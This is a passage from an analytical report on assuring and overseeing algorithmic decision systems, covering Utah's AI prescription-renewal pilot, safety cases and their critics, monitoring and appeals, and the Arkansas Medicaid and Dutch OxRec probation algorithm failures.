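- Require access to the record, or else a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician.
- Recommend both, and record the reason if the patient declines.
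- Change nothing.

It chose the second. Its main argument was that a strict requirement would hinder access to care by burdening the patients the pilot could help most, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also pointed out that pharmacists in most states can already issue emergency refills without seeing a full record, and clinics often approve renewals with little individual review.

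The argument about access is strong, but the strict option would have let patients without a record see a clinician for free. The comparison with pharmacists is weaker, because an emergency refill covers a gap, while the pilot can supply a patient for months. The Office also cited physician review as a reason not to require records, but that review ends with phase one. A better rule would let the AI approve a drug alone only if it had the test results that the drug calls for.

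The Office's own recommendations would partly achieve this. It proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. Patients on blood thinners such as apixaban would start with a 30-day supply, answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days. For the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone, the company would need a recent blood test on file. These proposals seem inconsistent with the Office's claim that the list already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. State slides later reported that one drug had been removed and that requirements for health records had been improved.

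A critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine* made the same point on 31 August. According to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues found nothing in the public materials to show that the system had access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. Safe use of levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the approved list, requires blood tests.

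Jaiswal and colleagues were also concerned about responsibility. When a physician renews the wrong drug, the patient can complain about a named person with a licence and insurance. In the pilot, responsibility is divided among the developer, a contracted physician, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Those terms cap damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees and require individual arbitration. In May the Office had already proposed lifting the cap for renewal decisions and deleting a clause that denied liability for malpractice. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, and Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. But a patient would still struggle to prove what went wrong, because the state exempted the company from the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and make it available.

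### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case brings together results like these as evidence in a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people, and also uses them for railways, nuclear plants and military equipment. An operator has to explain why its own installation is safe, which following a checklist of general rules wouldn't show.

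A safety case has three parts. The claim is what the author wants others to accept, including the conditions under which it holds. The evidence consists of test results, inspections and records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and organisations leave it out more often than the other two. For example, if the claim is "the AI is safe" and the evidence is "physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations", the argument has to explain why agreement from physicians who lacked the laboratory results is evidence of safety.

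The main claim for Utah's pilot might be that, for patients with a verified prescription, letting the AI renew the listed drugs without prior review causes no more serious harm than the way patients renew them now. This would be true only if all of the following smaller claims were true.

| Smaller claim | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI renews only the drug and dose that a clinician prescribed | It checks a photograph of the label and a national prescription database | Results of tests with wrong, old or forged labels |
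| It has the facts it needs | It asks about symptoms, allergies and other drugs | A comparison with patients' full records |
| It decides correctly on those facts | The first physician agreed with 91% of recommended renewals | Independent reviewers, and separate results for each drug group |
| It escalates the cases it shouldn't decide | Physicians thought 69% of escalations appropriate | A count of cases it approved but should have escalated |
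| Somebody notices and stops harm | Monthly reports, complaints and calls from pharmacists | Routine contact with patients after a renewal |
| Patients do no worse than under present practice | None | A comparison group |

The argument depends on all six claims, so a strong result for one can't make up for a missing result for another. The claim about facts is the weakest, because no amount of agreement among reviewers can strengthen it. The last claim has no evidence. Based on what the state has published, the case supports continuing phase one. It might also support phase two for drugs that are safe without blood tests, such as allergy tablets, if a physician reviews each renewal within a day or two. It doesn't support letting the AI act alone for every drug on the list.

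Laying out the claims also reduces the number of cases needed. If a separate program blocks any change of drug or dose, engineers can test that program exhaustively and don't need 30,000 patients to support the first claim. They still need statistical evidence for hazards that design can't remove.

### Safety cases for AI

Makers of health software in England already have to write a clinical safety case under an NHS standard, DCB0129, and a companion standard requires one from the hospital that installs the software. A maker can't write the whole case alone, since it doesn't know how many staff each clinic has available to review escalations.

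Machine learning makes a safety case harder to argue because nobody wrote the rules that the software follows. In 2021 Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method called AMLAS, in which developers justify each step, from the choice of training data to the conditions of use. For a renewal system, they would have to explain why an AI tested on urgent care should be reliable for chronic disease. A related proposal from York, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), adds questions of fairness, such as whether the people who bear the risk also receive the benefit.

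*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorts the arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause harm, that outside controls would prevent it from doing so, that it will behave well even though it could cause harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. The paper is about catastrophes, but the first three arguments also fit a prescription pilot. Doctronic's AI can't renew opioids because they aren't on the list. In phase one, physicians' review controls the other risks. By phase three, the argument rests mainly on the AI's own good behaviour, so the evidence that was enough for phase one is no longer enough.

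Regulators could also judge AI more as they judge doctors. Bressman (2026) criticises Utah's approach in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* and, as TechTarget reports, wants a licensing framework with common standards of readiness. Utah officials are considering a similar model, with federal evaluation followed by a monitored "digital residency". They are also considering models based on clinical trials, physician supervision or oversight throughout the software's life. A licence would let patients compare products by one standard. But a general exam can't show whether a particular pilot has enough staff or the right list of drugs, so a licensed AI would still need a safety case for each use.

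### Leveson's objection and the Nimrod

Leveson, who developed STPA, is a prominent critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who have to show that a system is safe will collect favourable results and interpret doubtful ones as favourable too. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, starting while they can still change the design.

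Her best evidence is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The danger had been part of the design for decades, and BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. He found that those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the work as paperwork. When BAE Systems presented the results to its customer, over 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% or so were unclassified. Neither the Ministry of Defence's project team nor QinetiQ, its independent adviser, checked the work properly. Haddon-Cave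 concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

Defenders of the method can reply that the Nimrod shows what happens when people write a safety case badly. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the equipment write them. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" so that writers would stop assuming from the start that the equipment was safe. Defenders can add that every official who approves a system relies on some argument, which is harder to challenge if it isn't written down. The inquiry could identify the Nimrod team's mistakes partly because many of them were in what the team had written.

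Some defenders have changed the method to meet Leveson's objection. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask authors to search for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false even if its evidence is true, and to record how they dealt with each one. In the Utah case, a defeater for the 91% agreement rate is that the physicians saw only what the AI had gathered. The author would have to compare some renewals with full records or withdraw the claim.

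One disaster can't show how often safety cases fail, and neither side has much evidence on whether they prevent accidents. Leveson is right about the bias, though, and the pilot already provides an example. The company publicises the 97% figure, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approves it. But the 13 renewals that both physicians disputed became public only because journalists asked for the records. Searching for defeaters will achieve little if the company does it itself, and QinetiQ's failure shows that an independent adviser is no safeguard unless they examine the evidence.

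Before phase two, the state could therefore pay clinicians from outside the company to write the strongest case against proceeding. They should have access to every disputed renewal and receive the same fee whatever the state decides. Officials could publish the clinicians' document beside Doctronic's and explain in writing why they found one more convincing. The licensing board is an obvious candidate. Its members have already called for suspension and may be biased too, but that matters less in a document meant to find fault.

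## Monitoring, appeal and withdrawal

A safety case describes a system as it was at the time of testing. After release, suppliers change the software, the people it assesses change, and staff get used to its answers. The organisation running the system therefore has to keep checking it and give people a way to challenge decisions that the checks miss.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
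|---|---|---|
| Error rate in each group | A fault that affects only some people | Small groups supply few cases to check |
| How often staff overrule the software | Reviewers who have stopped checking | A falling rate also fits software that has improved |
| Appeals and their outcomes | Repeated mistakes about one illness or rule | Most people never appeal |
| The mix of people assessed | Cases unlike those in the training data | People can look the same on paper but behave differently |
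| What happens to people afterwards | Harm that never enters the system's own records | Results take months, and other causes interfere |

Overall accuracy is not in the table because it can hide a serious fault. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a month, 9,000 about people in a large group and 1,000 about people in a small one. It gets 5% wrong in each group, which is 450 errors in the large group and 50 in the small one. After an update, errors in the small group double to 100, while those in the large group fall to 400. The total is still 500, so a manager who watches only overall accuracy sees 95% in both months. Even if the large group's results hadn't improved, overall accuracy would have fallen only to 94.5%.

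Random checks can miss this too. An auditor who rechecks 100 of the 10,000 decisions will see about ten from the small group, with an average of half an error among them before the update and one after it. Checking 300 decisions from the small group works much better because the expected number of errors rises from 15 to 30. If the agency investigates whenever an auditor finds 23 or more errors, it will catch a doubling of the error rate about 93% of the time and raise a false alarm in about 3% of ordinary months.

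Some harm never appears in the data of the programme that caused it. If software cuts a disabled man's home care and he falls while alone, his injury appears in the hospital's records but not in the care programme's. If he then moves into a nursing home, he drops out of the programme's figures. An agency can find such cases only by contacting a random sample of people some weeks after the decision.

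### Arkansas

In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm to decide how much home care about 8,000 disabled people should get from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The algorithm came from interRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers. Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, explains that it used about 60 of the answers from a long assessment to sort people into categories, each with a set number of care hours. For some people, scoring a three instead of a four on one item meant losing dozens of hours a month.

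*Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) describes the case of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat and dress. His care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although his condition hadn't changed.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued. During the case its lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked the algorithm's designer, Brant Fries, to work out one plaintiff's category from her assessment. A lawyer for the state then admitted that the software had been using the wrong calculation. The vendor had installed a version that did not account for diabetes problems, and Fries later reported that this had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries. The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave wrong results for hundreds of people and in most cases lowered their hours.

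The vendor accepted blame for the cerebral palsy fault. Fries denied that leaving out diabetes was an error, since New York used the same version. His report did, however, call the other version a "slightly better" match for Arkansas. The well-known 19% are therefore people who lost out under a disputed version of the formula. But the state had not knowingly chosen that version, and nobody had told the people affected that a choice existed.

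Neither organisation was well placed to notice the error. The vendor believed it had installed the right formula, so software that followed the formula looked correct. The agency expected hours to change because it thought the nurses had been inconsistent, and complaints about cuts fitted that expectation. It also had no forecast to compare with the results, because the state had never projected how large the cuts would be, De Liban found, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). The nurses met the patients but couldn't see how the formula worked, and told people that the computer had decided.

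Staff could easily have found the diabetes fault before launch by entering pairs of invented patients who were identical except that one had diabetes, and seeing that the hours never differed. The agency could also have listed everyone whose hours fell sharply while their health stayed the same, and asked a nurse to look at a sample.

### The Dutch probation service

A similar fault lasted longer in the Netherlands, where probation officers use a tool called OxRec to help estimate whether a suspect or offender will commit another crime. The officers then advise prosecutors and judges. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), found that the probation service had never used the tool correctly since introducing it in 2018.

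The software had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for everybody else, so it rated prisoners too low and other people too high. It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. The service had also chosen to treat everyone as free of severe mental illness, so scores were too low for people with psychosis.

To measure the effect, the inspectorate ran about 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through the correct and the faulty versions. For reoffending in general, the faults changed the risk category in 21% of combinations, and about two-thirds of those changes understated the risk. For violent reoffending, they changed it in 6%. The simulation counted every combination once, but some are far more common than others among real suspects, so these figures aren't the share of real people put in the wrong category. With about 43,500 uses a year, even a much smaller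 share would mean thousands of people since 2018.

OxRec's formula is public, so an engineer could have calculated a few cases by hand and compared the results with the software's. The inspectorate found too few software tests, no regular comparison of predictions with later offences, and no single person or body in charge of the tool across the three organisations that make up the service. Officers were unlikely to catch the fault either. They heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin, and their final ratings matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. Nobody recorded their opinion before they saw the score, so it is unclear from this figure alone whether they agreed with the tool or deferred to it.

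Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times (2026) that the errors arose in the local software, which the developers had no part in. He also rejected the inspectorate's criticism that the tool relied on old Swedish data, because his team had adapted it for Dutch use. His point about the software is fair, but the adaptation only lowered everyone's scores and kept the weights calculated from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. The tool also separated reoffenders from others less well in the Netherlands, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.75 in Sweden.

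The inspectorate warned the service in July 2025, and the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. It stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public. People who had already been misjudged received no redress. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) expressed regret but argued that nobody can establish afterwards whether officers would have given different advice, because a human judgement can't be reconstructed.

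That is true of the judgement but not of the score. The inspectorate noted that the service could have retrained OxRec on data collected since 2018, which suggests that the service still holds many of the answers. It could use them to recalculate the scores, find people whose category had been too high, and offer a fresh assessment to those still in prison or under supervision. Judges could do the same for published rulings, 97 of which mention an OxRec estimate.

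### What makes an appeal effective

A person who has lost care or liberty needs someone to correct their own case, which monitoring for patterns does not do. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and a hearing before their payments stop. Courts have since applied the same rule to payment reductions.

Notice must arrive before the decision takes effect, and the reasons must be specific enough to dispute. Brown and colleagues report that a federal court required Arkansas to name the assessment items behind each cut in care hours and to mention the algorithm. A court in Idaho required the state to give people their scores but did not require it to mention the budget tool that processed them. Arkansas's rule is better, because someone who doesn't know that software set their hours has no reason to suspect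 a coding mistake.

Anyone hearing an appeal must be able to reject the software's answer. Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the people affected by Idaho's tool, told Lecher that appeals were "really meaningless", since the officials hearing them felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result. Officials should judge the case before seeing the software's output, and should also be able to order a check of the software itself. Idaho had built its tool from 733 usable records out of 3,512 and kept the formula secret. People may also need help with an appeal, and the Idaho court ordered the state to make sure that everyone had a suitable representative before it confirmed a cut.

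Appeals should have a deadline for the agency as well as for the person appealing, and care should continue until the agency decides. Arkansas had a written rule like this. But the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts* (2020) describes a lawsuit alleging that some people lost care despite appealing promptly. The suit also alleges that one overloaded employee checked whether every appeal had arrived on time, and that his job was vacant for about 20 months after he left.

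Continuing care during an appeal costs money, and some people will appeal only to delay a justified cut. Federal Medicaid rules let a state recover the cost if the appeal fails, but that threat also frightens people with good cases. An agency would do better to decide quickly. Deciding Ledgerwood's appeal in two weeks would limit the disputed care to 48 hours, compared with more than 600 if the decision took six months.

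Preserving liberty is harder, because a person in jail has already lost it. A very short deadline for review matters most in such cases, and might have spared Angela Lipps most of her months in jail. People killed in a strike cannot appeal, so armies have to rely on checks before a strike and investigation after it.

A successful appeal should also lead to a search for other people with the same problem. In Michigan, a lawyer whose client wrongly lost Medicaid coverage couldn't get a meeting with officials to find out what had gone wrong in the state's computer system, according to WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*. Such cases may become more common in 2027, when states will check eligibility for Medicaid and the food aid programme SNAP more often and plan to use AI for some of that work.

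### How few people appeal

KFF, an American health policy research organisation, reported in January 2025 that private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the refusals, but the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered. People who bought insurance on the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and insurers reversed 44% of the denials they appealed. These figures cover decisions by staff as well as by software.

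The overturn rate can't show what share of all refusals were wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a determined doctor, and some win because they send a document that was missing the first time. At the Medicare rates, 1,000 refusals lead to 117 appeals and about 96 reversals. If every other refusal was right, 9.6% were wrong, but if the unappealed refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, 82% were.

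A low rate of successful appeals is not reassuring either. In Arkansas, only 9 of 196 people won their appeals over one period before the federal ruling, mostly on procedural grounds. During that time, the software was miscalculating care for hundreds of people, and reviewers upheld its results without knowing that the formula was wrong.

As with WISeR's denials, finding the real error rate requires an independent review of a random sample. If reviewers found 60 errors in a random sample of 200 refusals that nobody appealed, the error rate among unappealed refusals would be about 30%, with a plausible range of 24% to 37%. Appeal outcomes are more useful as an early warning. If ten decisions are reversed in a month and all involve diabetes, somebody should check how the software handles diabetes, whatever the overall error rate.

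### Reporting incidents

An organisation that finds a fault may be the only one that knows about it, even if others use the same software. Aviation deals with this by requiring reports: American operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a flight control failure, even if nobody was hurt. Pilots and other staff can also report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

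Makers of medical devices in the United States must report deaths and serious injuries that their product may have caused, usually within 30 days. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. A similar rule for decision systems would have covered both Arkansas's miscoding and the swapped Dutch formulas as soon as anyone found them, without proof that the errors had harmed a particular person.

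Much AI falls outside incident-reporting rules. Decision-support software that Congress exempted from medical device regulation is also exempt from medical device reporting, so a hospital that spots a dangerous recommendation might tell only the supplier. American police have no national duty to report a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition search, and the known cases come mostly from lawsuits and journalists. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights, normally within 15 days. That duty depends on the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed, and it won't cover purely military systems.

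A 2017 law requires the Pentagon to give Congress a yearly report on civilian casualties from its operations. The report doesn't have to say whether software recommended the target, so even a complete one wouldn't reveal that one system kept making the same mistake. Armies have good reasons not to publish a weakness that an enemy could exploit. They could still report it to a body with security clearance that serves all the forces using the software, much as pilots report safety problems to NASA.

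Public databases can't fill these gaps, because they mostly repeat what the press has already found. The AI Incident Database entry on Arkansas is based on two outside reports, from 2018 and 2022, about an algorithm introduced in 2016. OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026), an entry in another public monitor, is dated the day the findings came out, more than seven years after the fault began. Hoffmann therefore recommends wider incident reporting, along with complaint procedures run by the organisations that use AI, so that people needn't go to court.

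### Withdrawing a system

Managers should decide beforehand what would make them withdraw a system. Suitable triggers include a doubling of errors in any group, a fault that has wrongly cut care or lengthened detention, and the loss of the data needed for monitoring. For each trigger, they should name a person with the authority to act and set a time limit for acting.

The Dutch service had no such rule. The inspectorate thought it logical to suspend OxRec if the service couldn't fix the faults quickly, but the pause came seven months after the first warning. At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool about 25,000 more times in those months, though the swapped formulas had been corrected for part of that time. In van Bruggen (2026), *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, the minister in charge told parliament that an earlier pause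 would not have been responsible, because staff first needed new working arrangements. That is a reason to prepare those arrangements before adopting a tool. Officers now rely on a structured questionnaire and their own judgement, with checks such as a second reader. The minister promised an update in autumn 2026, and the service intends to bring OxRec back once it has made the improvements.

Arkansas had even less to fall back on when a state judge barred its algorithm in May 2018 because the agency hadn't given the public proper notice of it (Associated Press, 2018). When state officials asked whether they could award hours without it, a federal official replied that they couldn't let nurses use their discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The old method had worked for years, but the state could no longer count on being allowed to use it. An agency should therefore get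 its manual alternative approved along with the software and keep enough trained staff to run it.

The replacement also needs testing. Arkansas brought in a different system, which classified 30% of people on the programme as ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side.

Stopping the software doesn't correct the decisions it has already made. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system that made roughly 48,000 fraud accusations, and a later state review found that 93% of the fraud determinations were wrong, according to Brown and colleagues. Nobody could have learned that error rate from the few people who appealed. An agency should first correct decisions that are still doing harm, such as a continuing cut in care, and contact the people affected without waiting for them to complain.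 Arkansas officials at first discussed treating people who hadn't appealed as having given up their rights, although the agency hadn't known about the software fault either. One of the officials eventually wrote that compensating people "feels like the right thing to do".

People harmed by these systems often bear the loss first and wait years for any remedy. Legal Aid of Arkansas (2023) announced that Arkansas had agreed that year to pay $460,000 to settle the second lawsuit and to give Legal Aid regular figures on how many people appeal in time. Idaho's case had lasted even longer. Eppink (2023) told the US Senate that the families were still in court a decade after suing and more than seven years after winning. The agency that made the decision should restore lost care and pay compensation at once, then recover the vendor's share under their contract. The agency can insist on such a clause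 before it buys the software, whereas a patient has no contract with the vendor and usually doesn't know its name.
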